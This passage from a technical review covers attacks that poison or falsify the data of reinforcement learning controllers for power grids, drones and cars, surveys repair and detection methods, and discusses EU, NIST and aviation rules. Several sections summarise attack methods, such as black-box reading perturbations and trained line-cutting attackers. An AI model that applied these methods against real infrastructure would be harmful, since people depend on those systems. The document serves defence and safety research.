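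Operators will rarely have a complete list of the false data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), a study of models that learn from labelled examples, found that popular methods failed unless someone had identified nearly all the manipulated data. Even retraining from scratch without the identified examples failed because, as Schoepf and Foster explain in *Potion* (2024), the new model learns the same fault from the manipulated examples that remain. Their method works from a partial list and lowers the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. Even a complete list does not guarantee success, since results in *MUBox* (2025), which tested image classifiers, varied significantly with the type of attack.

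A model can also pass the usual tests of unlearning and still be unsafe. In Haider and colleagues' experiment, ordinary unlearning removed the false outputs and brought average accuracy close to normal, but the charging stations still drew more than four times their normal load. Extending clean training from 200 rounds to 2,000 reduced the share of test cases in which the charging network broke physical limits only from 15.9% to 15.3%. Operators would therefore need to test a repaired controller on the grid or a good simulation of it, and to check rare conditions such as peak demand as well as average accuracy.

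Attackers can also abuse deletion requests, as Ye, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Data Duplication* (2025) and Wang, Li and colleagues in *UBA-ORL* (2026).

### Preparing a model of the environment in advance

*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) describes a way to recover after an attacker has altered an agent's training environment. The method has three stages, called preparation, diagnosis and recovery.

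Preparation takes place while a group of agents train, each in its own environment. The environments follow the same rules but may differ in settings such as the steepness of a slope. A central server keeps a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The aim is a model that becomes accurate in any one of these environments after seeing a little data from it. In each round, the server sends the model's parameters $\theta$ to all $K$ agents. Agent $i$ adjusts them using one batch of its own steps, then measures the prediction error on another batch:

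$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{adjust}}(\theta), \qquad \text{server's aim:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta'_i)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The server changes $\theta$ to reduce the average error that remains after the agents make their adjustments. This is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

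In the diagnosis stage, a poisoned agent downloads the shared parameters, collects a few episodes in its deployment environment, and adjusts the model to fit them. To recover, it uses the adjusted model to simulate what would happen next. A model-free agent uses the simulated steps to correct its value estimates, while a model-based agent uses them to plan.

The main test used a "3D" grid world, a map of 25 cells whose elevations affect how easily the agent can move between them. Ten agents took part in the preparation, and the attacker had poisoned one of them. That agent recovered good performance after two episodes in the true environment. An agent that tried to build its own model from the same amount of data failed.

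The ten environments began with identical settings, however, so nine unpoisoned agents had already supplied data from the environment the poisoned one had to learn. In a harder test, the attacker poisoned all ten, and the agents still recovered, though slightly more slowly and less completely. A simpler system that averaged the agents' models failed completely in that test.

Xu and colleagues also tested CartPole agents that had trained with a pole length of 0.5 and then had to balance poles with lengths between 0.1 and 0.9. The model-free agents scored close to the maximum of 500 within ten episodes. Agents that built a model without the server's help did worse than if they had kept their poisoned policies, because the inaccurate model corrupted their value estimates.

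Recovery is fast because of prior knowledge gathered during preparation, and the count of two episodes leaves out the time spent gathering it. The method assumes that the server is secure. Every agent trusts the parameters it downloads, so someone who took over the server could mislead the whole group. The environments must also share a common structure, which is plausible for a fleet of similar vehicles but may not be for a one-off chemical plant. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the true reward function, so the method as tested corrects for false dynamics but not false rewards. The real system must also get through the diagnostic episodes safely.

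### Adapting from recent history

Some agents can adapt without any change to their weights. An *in-context* agent chooses each action by passing a record of its recent states, actions and rewards through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. By training on many related tasks, it learns to identify its current task from this record. Like a frozen policy, it has fixed weights, but false rewards can still mislead it during use because they enter the record.

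Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, added a training phase in which attackers learned to falsify rewards while the agent learned to pick the best action anyway. In their simplest test, the agent chose among five options 500 times. Each option's average reward lay between 0 and 1, and the attacker could falsify the reward for a random 40% of the choices.

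The table compares the agent's total regret with that of its original version and two standard methods, where lower is better. Thompson sampling picks each option roughly as often as the evidence suggests it is the best, and UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option with the highest plausible value. Both methods have versions designed to resist false rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

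| Method | No attack | Random false rewards | Attacker trained against this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context agent, trained with attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Original in-context agent | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The new training greatly reduced the harm from a deliberate attacker but did not help against random false rewards. Protection also depended on the kind of attacker the agent trained against. When an attacker chose its false rewards based on what the agent had done so far, regret rose to 88. Training against such attackers lowered it to 37, but raised regret to 21 when there was no attack.

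The advantage was smaller on a grid with two goals. Each agent faced an attacker trained against it, again with 40% of steps open to attack. The in-context agent earned a true reward of 242 per episode. Q-learning earned 225 and natural policy gradient, another standard method, earned 229, which is within the margin of error. But those two had first practised for 100 episodes on the same task, while the in-context agent started with an empty record.

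As in Xu and colleagues' method, much of the work takes place beforehand, in this case by training the agent on 200 versions of the five-option task with a teacher that knew the best action in each. When the teacher gave the second-best option 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

These experiments measure how well an agent performs during an attack, not how fast it recovers afterwards. In principle, recovery could be very quick, because the false rewards exist only in the agent's record and operators could erase them by emptying it. The agent would then have to explore the task again. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test this approach.

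### Comparing the methods

The speeds in the table below come from different tasks, and none of these studies tested all the repairs on the same poisoned agent, so the table cannot show which repair is fastest overall.

| Method | What it needs | Reported speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy and replay clean data | Start date of the attack, clean copy, clean data | 2 seconds, for a controller that did not use reinforcement learning | The copy is missing, altered or too recent |
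| Filter the replay memory | New true steps from the affected states | Adapted where ordinary memories failed; no attack tested | False steps remain where the agent no longer goes |
| Reset the network | A clean replay memory | A few thousand steps; no attack tested | Performance drops sharply at first; false steps in memory teach the old lesson again |
| Unlearn selected data | A list of nearly all the false data | About 1.5% of retraining time | Missed data keep the fault alive; the result may break physical limits |
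| Prepare a shared model | Secure server, similar environments, known rewards | Two episodes on a grid, ten on CartPole | The server is compromised, or the attacker falsified the rewards |
| Adapt from recent history | Many training tasks with known best actions | Within one 500-step episode, during the attack | The attacker behaves differently from those in training |

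## Recovery time in safety-critical systems and the case for reliable reinforcement learning

Whether any of these repairs is fast enough depends on the machine. A building can be too warm for an afternoon without hurting anyone, but a drone that dives because of a false altitude reading may crash within seconds.

### The safety deadline

Suppose an attack begins at time zero and would bring the system to an unsafe state at time $T$ if nobody intervened. To be sure of preventing that, the defenders need

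$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < T$$

The first term is the time until an alarm, the second is the time to hand control to something trustworthy, and the third is the time to bring the system back. The system must also stay safe while it recovers.

A late alarm uses up time and also lengthens the recovery, because the system has drifted further. A slide in CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025) states that "Untimely recovery is just as no recovery". Suppose a system becomes unsafe after five seconds and needs half a second to switch controllers. If the alarm comes after two seconds and correcting the drift takes one second, the total is 3.5 seconds. If the alarm comes after 3.5 seconds and correcting the drift takes 1.5 seconds, the total is 5.5 seconds, and the defence has failed even though the alarm was correct.

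An agent left to relearn by itself has no alarm or switch, so its recovery time depends on how fast it learns. The table converts the earlier counts for unlearning a false value and for replacing a full replay memory into times, assuming ten updates or new experiences a second.

| Event | Updates or experiences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The system becomes unsafe | 50 | 5 seconds |
| A false value falls to a tenth, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 230 | 23 seconds |
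| A false value falls to a tenth, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 2,302 | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| True experiences overwrite a replay memory | 50,000 | 83 minutes |

After five seconds, the false value has shrunk by 39% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and by 5% at $\gamma = 0.99$. The comparison makes recovery look faster than it is, because relearning starts only when the attacker lets true signals return.

Faster learning would help only if the agent also received genuine experience faster. It would need 46 genuine steps a second to fit 230 updates into five seconds. A slow process is not necessarily safer, because the agent also learns slowly. At one update every 15 minutes, 230 updates take almost two and a half days. It is therefore more useful to ask how many control steps the system can survive.

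Some machines have very few control steps in which to recover. In *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues calculated recovery deadlines for five simulated systems, including an electric motor, an aircraft's pitch control and a quadrotor drone. The deadlines ranged from 3 to 21 control steps after the alarm, or 0.06 to 2 seconds. The longer deadlines may be underestimates, because the method looks only a limited number of steps ahead.

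The tightest case was a turning vehicle with falsified wheel-speed data. The attack ran for 1.6 seconds before the alarm, which left 60 milliseconds to recover. The example shows how detection can use up nearly all the time available, but not how quickly a real detector would react, because the researchers chose the alarm time.

### Attacks on power-grid agents

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked two agents that had won competitions in running a simulated power grid. The agents switched connections and adjusted generators to keep power flowing, with each step representing five minutes. The attacker disconnected power lines in the simulation at most once every 50 steps and could choose from only about a sixth of them. It had access to the agent's network weights and was trained by reinforcement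 learning to choose which lines to cut, with the agent's losses as its reward.

The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, with a maximum of 864, or three days. The KAIST and PARL teams built the agents.

| Agent and test grid | No attacker | Random disconnections | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, large grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |
| KAIST, large grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| KAIST, small grid | 813 | 343 | 160 |

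The trained attacker cut the PARL agent's time without a blackout from three days to 35 minutes. Keeping the agent secret would not have been enough protection, because an attacker trained against the KAIST agent cut the survival of a different competition entry from 451 steps to 98.

These agents received an accurate picture of the damaged grid, so they were not deceived. Random disconnections also did most of the harm on the large grids, so the agents coped badly even with unplanned line failures. Pan and colleagues didn't test a conventional controller under the same disconnections, and some of those blackouts may have been hard for anyone to prevent. But some were avoidable, since the KAIST agent lasted 333 steps under attack on the large grid after training against the attacker, compared with 46 for the original agent in the same test.

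False readings can also do serious harm, especially when the agent handles grid emergencies. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) studied agents that disconnect some customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover for everyone else. In their simulation, the voltage had to return to 95% of its normal level within four seconds. The attacker slightly altered the agent's voltage and load readings to keep it from disconnecting anyone.

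Without an attack, the voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. Five attacks that were designed to prevent recovery and used full knowledge of the agent's network raised this to between 27% and 39%. Five general-purpose attacks with changes of the same average size raised it only to 0.9%, although they lowered the agent's reward. Anyone who had tested only the general-purpose attacks would have concluded that the grid still recovered on time.

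The false readings also worked on two other agents whose networks the attacker did not know, increasing the time below the curve by an average of 27 and 15 percentage points. As a defence, Wan, Zeng and Sun replaced the latest reading with the recent one that differed from it most. Under the most damaging attack, two versions of this defence reduced the time below the curve from 39% to 16% and 3%. But a grid that misses its four-second limit even occasionally can still suffer a blackout.

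An attacker may need very little access to fool an agent. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who could observe the grid's readings and test inputs on the agent, but knew nothing about its neural network. The attacker estimated which direction to push each reading by trying small changes and comparing the agent's responses. Changes limited to 5% on a normalised scale made one agent charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours of a simulated day.

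An attack can change most of an agent's actions without greatly worsening its performance. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked an agent that managed a building's battery in a simulator built on recorded energy data. They scored electricity use so that 1 meant the same consumption as without the agent. The agent normally scored 0.88. One type of attack changed about 99% of its actions but raised the score only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because charging a little more or less than planned makes little difference.

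When the attacker instead forced the worst possible action at every step, the score rose to 3.27. That attack changed temperature readings by several degrees at a time, which an operator could easily notice. A subtler attack tried to make the battery charge when it should discharge, and vice versa. It raised the score to 0.96 for this agent and 1.24 for one that could choose any charging rate. Attacking one building would not endanger a grid, so an attacker who wanted to cause a blackout would have to attack many buildings or a very large consumer.

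### Attacks on driving agents

In traffic, a system may have only a fraction of a second to recover. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, tested three driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The car travelled at 16 metres a second and had to overtake six cars travelling at 6 metres a second. The conventional system began to change lanes when it came within 2 metres of the car ahead. At those speeds, it would close the gap in 0.2 seconds, or two control steps.

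The attacker added a limited bias to the steering during lane changes and overtaking to cause a side collision. It had no access to the driving system's internals and sensed the car's situation through either a camera or a motion sensor, which is easier to hide. It learned when and how to interfere by training in the simulator.

All three systems finished 30 test runs without a collision when nobody attacked them. Under attack, the conventional system, built from separate modules for planning and steering, handled small disturbances well but was highly vulnerable to large ones. A reinforcement learning agent that drove directly from images withstood strong attacks better but followed its path less precisely in normal driving. The third system, which gave a learned agent processed measurements instead of images, stayed stable up to a certain attack strength but performed much worse beyond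 it.

Wu and colleagues combined the first two approaches. They steered the car with conventional feedback and added a learned correction when a detector registered a mismatch between the car's commands and its motion. This reduced deviation from the planned path by up to 78% under attack. The learned correction made the car safer in this case, but only after it had been trained against attacks and when the detector switched it on.

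All the grid and driving results above come from simulation. There is less evidence from real equipment, and it concerns different situations. Slooff and colleagues attacked a real microcontroller running their own test firmware, and the controllers at Natanz did not learn. None of these studies documents an attack on a reinforcement learning agent in commercial service. Such attacks may be rare, or it may be that few such agents control anything dangerous and few operators publish their incidents. The simulations show possible failures but do not estimate how often they will occur.

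### Detection that leaves time to recover

Engineers have studied recovery mostly for *cyber-physical systems*, machines that a computer controls through sensors and actuators. Most of this work concerns conventional controllers, but the physical problem is the same for a learned one.

A common detector predicts each reading from the previous reading and the last command. It adds up the recent prediction errors and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $\tau$:

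$$\sum_{i=t-W}^{t} \left| \hat{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i \right| > \tau$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted reading, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the reading that arrived, and $W$ is the number of past steps the detector looks back. Designers usually set $\tau$ by balancing missed attacks against false alarms, without considering how close the machine is to danger.

*Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, describes a detector whose alarm threshold depends on the danger. At every step, the detector works out where the machine could really be, given the possible errors in its readings. It then checks whether a controller could still bring the machine back safely from each of the next three steps. It lowers the threshold if safe recovery is becoming doubtful, so that the alarm comes sooner, and raises it if there is time to spare, to avoid false alarms.

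They compared the new detector with two ordinary ones on three simulated systems and three types of attack, with 100 runs for each combination. In 37 to 95 of every 100 runs, an ordinary detector raised the alarm only after a safe recovery could no longer be guaranteed, which never happened with the new detector. A system can lose this guarantee without crashing, so these figures overstate how often the machine would have come to harm.

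The new detector also gave fewer false alarms than the other two in seven of the nine combinations. However, its false-alarm rate depended heavily on sensor quality. For a line of vehicles driving close together, quadrupling the noise and halving the range of acceptable distances raised the rate from 0 to 53%. Each false alarm puts the vehicles into a recovery mode that performs worse than normal driving, and operators might well switch off a detector that did this so often.

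A hardware test with a small four-wheeled car showed that a late alarm can prevent safe recovery. The car followed a circular track under two conventional controllers while the attacker falsified its motion sensor readings. An ordinary detector raised the alarm while the car was still on the track, but the car hit an obstacle while recovering. The new detector raised the alarm earlier, and the car returned to its path.

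The method assumes a linear model of the machine, known limits on the noise, and an attacker who corrupts only a few sensors. It looks for the machine's true state by finding the explanation of the data that requires the fewest corrupted sensors. An attacker who controls most of the sensors could make the uncorrupted ones look corrupted. The detector has the same limits described earlier for any test on data the attacker controls.

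### Estimating the state without the suspect sensors

After the alarm, the controller still needs to determine where the machine is. If several sensors measure the same quantity, it can rely on those that agree. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 papers on recovery and describes a car that compares the speeds of its four wheels, which should be nearly equal on a straight road. The car gives less weight to a wheel whose measured speed differs from the rest.

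This works only while most of the sensors are honest. For one well-known method, with $p$ sensors in total, the largest number of false ones it can tolerate is

$$q_{\max} = \left\lceil \tfrac{p}{2} - 1 \right\rceil$$

which is two out of five, or one out of four. The calculation also gets expensive near the limit.

When the controller can trust no current reading, it can start from the last state it knew to be true and work forward from the commands it has sent since. For a linear system this means repeating

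$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + B u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the command and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the machine responds. In the earlier tower example, the level was 52 when the attack began and the agent then raised it by 4 points three times. The command record therefore puts the level at 64, although the false reading is 54.

An accurate estimate needs an accurate starting point. If the controller starts from a record made just after the attack began, it uses the false reading of 42 and estimates 54, the same wrong value that the sensor gives. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a window of recent records that they treat as untrustworthy until enough time has passed for an attack to be detected. They assume that a detector reports the time the attack started.

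Errors in the model also add up. If each "raise" command actually lifted the level by 3.5 points instead of 4, the estimate would be 10 points out after 20 commands, as far out as the attacker's false readings. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes this problem in a drone whose recovery method cut off every sensor. The controller wrongly estimated that the drone was below its target altitude of 10 metres.

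If the detector can identify which sensors are false, cutting off only those sensors avoids some of these errors. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025), a drone recovered from false GPS data by using altitudes predicted from a physical model. A version that also used its remaining uncompromised sensors did slightly better. If an attacker controls every sensor, the drone has to fly on predictions alone, and their errors keep growing.

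### Backup controllers and the return to safety

A backup controller can take over when operators no longer trust the main one. In the *simplex* architecture, a complex controller does the normal work, and a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers have verified separately, serves as the backup. If the complex controller fails, the backup stabilises the machine while the complex one restarts. Engineers could use a reinforcement learning agent as the complex controller without changing the backup.

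The usual guarantee for this design assumes that the attacker can reach only the complex part. Lu and colleagues point out that the simple backup controller then still receives accurate sensor readings. If both controllers read the same falsified level in the tower, the backup may overfill it just as the agent did. One answer is to give the backup its own protected sensors. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) notes that an earlier design assumes such sensors and warns that this assumption may not hold under a strong enough attack.

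Shutting the program down is not always a safe alternative. Li, Wang and Zhang note in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that systems commonly respond to a detected software attack by crashing the program, which is unacceptable where a machine needs constant control. For example, a drone will fall if its controller stops.

The backup therefore has to find a sequence of commands that brings the machine to a target state before the deadline and keeps it safe at every step. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a standard optimisation problem. In their simulations, solving it took 0.7 to 11 milliseconds, never more than 55% of one control step, and the recovery succeeded in every case tested.

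Calculation therefore does not limit recovery, at least for small systems with good models. The guarantee requires that recovery starts immediately, the estimated start of the attack is accurate, and the linear model stays close to the real machine. Even then, a safe sequence of commands may not exist. According to a talk abstract from Chalmers, a Swedish technical university, large random disturbances can also make recovery infeasible or invalidate its guarantee.

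An attacker may also still be present after the alarm. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for factory equipment whose controller blocks certain actions that an attacker can unblock. The method moves the equipment to a set of states where the vulnerable actions are impossible, using a route that gives the attacker no new opening. The equipment can then keep working within those states, with restrictions. The more actions the attacker can unblock, the smaller this set may have to be. The method assumes that the controller detects each attack as soon as it takes effect.

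### Why the case for reliability comes before deployment

A deceived agent may have no reason to change its behaviour, and relearning after the attack can take far longer than is safe. Other recovery methods can be fast enough, but engineers must prepare a detector, trustworthy sensors, a model of the machine and a backup controller in advance. If an unsafe failure would cause serious harm, they therefore need good evidence before deployment that the whole system will remain safe.

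Engineers need to show that the agent, its safeguards and the machine together meet the deadline for the attacks they consider plausible. The agent itself does not have to be perfect. A plant can tolerate a much less reliable controller if it has a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, because the valve needs no data that an attacker could falsify. In a slow process with independent gauges, a person may have hours to notice a problem.

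That test is demanding, and its result depends heavily on the choice of attacks. General-purpose attacks on emergency load shedding, for example, left voltage recovery almost unaffected. The test should therefore include attackers that aim to cause the harm itself, not only to change actions or lower scores. It should also measure the total time taken by detection, switching and recovery, because each can do well when tested separately and the total can still miss the deadline.

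Reliability also has drawbacks. Some of the robust agents described earlier performed much worse in normal conditions, and a cautious detector may interrupt safe operation many times for each real attack. A learned controller might also prevent more accidents in ordinary use than attacks on it would cause. The case for requiring strong evidence is therefore strongest where failure is severe and irreversible, and weaker where an operator can switch the agent off and lose only an hour's production.

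### Would freezing the policy solve the problem?

One reply is that an agent does not need to learn while it controls dangerous equipment. Designers can train it, test it and freeze its policy. This removes slow relearning, because an attack in service cannot leave false values behind. It also makes the engineers' test evidence much more useful, because the version they tested is the version that runs. Chen and colleagues observe that safety-critical processes have traditionally been static in this way, with each cycle running like the last.

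Freezing the policy does not protect the machine during an attack. The agents in the grid experiments were already trained, and the PARL agent's grid still blacked out after 35 minutes. A fixed policy can also be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues assumed that the driving system would not change after deployment, so their attacker could practise against it offline for as long as it needed.

Freezing an agent's weights also does not remove behaviour that an attacker taught it during training, such as the moon-landing agents' habit of hovering. In-context agents also have fixed weights, but false rewards can still mislead them after deployment.

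A frozen policy may stop fitting the machine over time as pumps wear out, customers change their habits and operators add new equipment. If engineers retrain the agent on data from service, an attacker can poison that data, and the old problem returns in a slower form. Retraining away from the live system still lets engineers check the data, test the new policy before they install it and keep the previous one in case they need to go back. This gives them hours or weeks to find a problem that an agent learning in service might act on within seconds. Retraining this way is probably the best compromise for most dangerous equipment, provided the sensors and the backup controller can protect the machine between updates.

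### Conventional controllers can be deceived too

Another reply is that conventional controllers have the same problem. At Natanz, the attackers deceived an ordinary control program. The model car that crashed after a late alarm had conventional controllers, as did the systems for which Zhang and colleagues calculated deadlines. Replacing a learned agent with a conventional controller would therefore not make false sensor data harmless, and it would be unfair to require safeguards only for learned agents.

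However, the harm may differ a lot. Chen and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning agents with a *model-predictive controller*, which uses a model of the grid to plan ahead and replans at every step. All three regulated voltage on two simulated grids. The attacker could change readings by up to 5% on a normalised scale. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then under attack. Numbers closer to zero are better.

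| Controller | Grid with 6 connection points | Grid with 39 connection points |
|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive control | −0.67 / −0.73 | −1.41 / −2.44 |
| Agent trained with proximal policy optimisation | −0.13 / −5.91 | −2.91 / −15.44 |
| Agent trained with advantage actor-critic | −0.31 / −3.06 | −1.42 / −8.21 |

The conventional controller lost far less on both grids. On the small grid, the learned agents did better than the conventional controller without an attack but much worse under attack, so a comparison under normal conditions would have favoured the less robust design.

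The comparison has limits. The conventional controller had an approximate model of the true grid, which the agents lacked. The researchers designed the attack with learned agents in mind, and an attack built for the conventional controller might have reduced its performance more. Results under attack also varied widely between tests. In the driving experiments, the ranking depended on the strength of the attack, and the agent that drove from images withstood strong attacks better than the conventional system did.

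The recovery methods described above can protect almost any controller, and Zhang and colleagues designed theirs as an addition that leaves the original controller unchanged. But these methods need a model of the machine to estimate its state, calculate the deadline and plan the return. Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they don't have a good model, and in those cases they may not be able to build the safeguards either.

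They can try to learn a model from data instead. Lu and colleagues review several recovery methods that do this, some with neural networks, and others that train a recovery controller by reinforcement learning. These methods need a lot of data from normal operation, and an attacker who has already poisoned that data could corrupt the recovery system along with the agent. A machine under attack may also enter states that the normal data do not cover.

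False data can also change how an agent that learns in service behaves after the attack. Fixed conventional controllers do not share this weakness, but adaptive ones, which adjust their own settings from measurements, can have a similar problem. The fair standard is therefore to require the same evidence of safety under attack for every controller. That evidence will often be harder to provide for reinforcement learning agents, and hardest for those that keep learning.

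### What law and guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to turning this standard into law. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage road traffic and supply electricity, gas and water. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that poison training data or use inputs designed to make a model fail.

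The article also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but does not require them in every case. For systems that continue to learn in service, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This requirement addresses one way an agent can reinforce its own errors, but does not ban continued learning or limit recovery time.

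These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 15 mostly does not apply to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

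The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025. It separates poisoning from *evasion*, its name for attacks that alter the inputs of a trained model, and describes possible defences and their limits. The document is voluntary guidance that gives developers a common vocabulary. Its distinction between the two attacks fits a frozen policy well, but for an agent that learns in service, one false reading can be both poisoning and evasion.

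Aviation authorities have been more cautious about letting systems learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. It excludes systems that keep learning after that, and it does not yet cover reinforcement learning. The paper is guidance issued ahead of later rules, so leaving these systems out does not legally ban them.

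The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. The agency plans to deal with the fixed kind first. The roadmap sets out how the agency intends to develop its methods and places no new duties on manufacturers. A company that wanted to certify an agent that learns in flight would still have to agree with the regulator on what evidence could show that the agent's updated policies will be as safe as the one the company tested.
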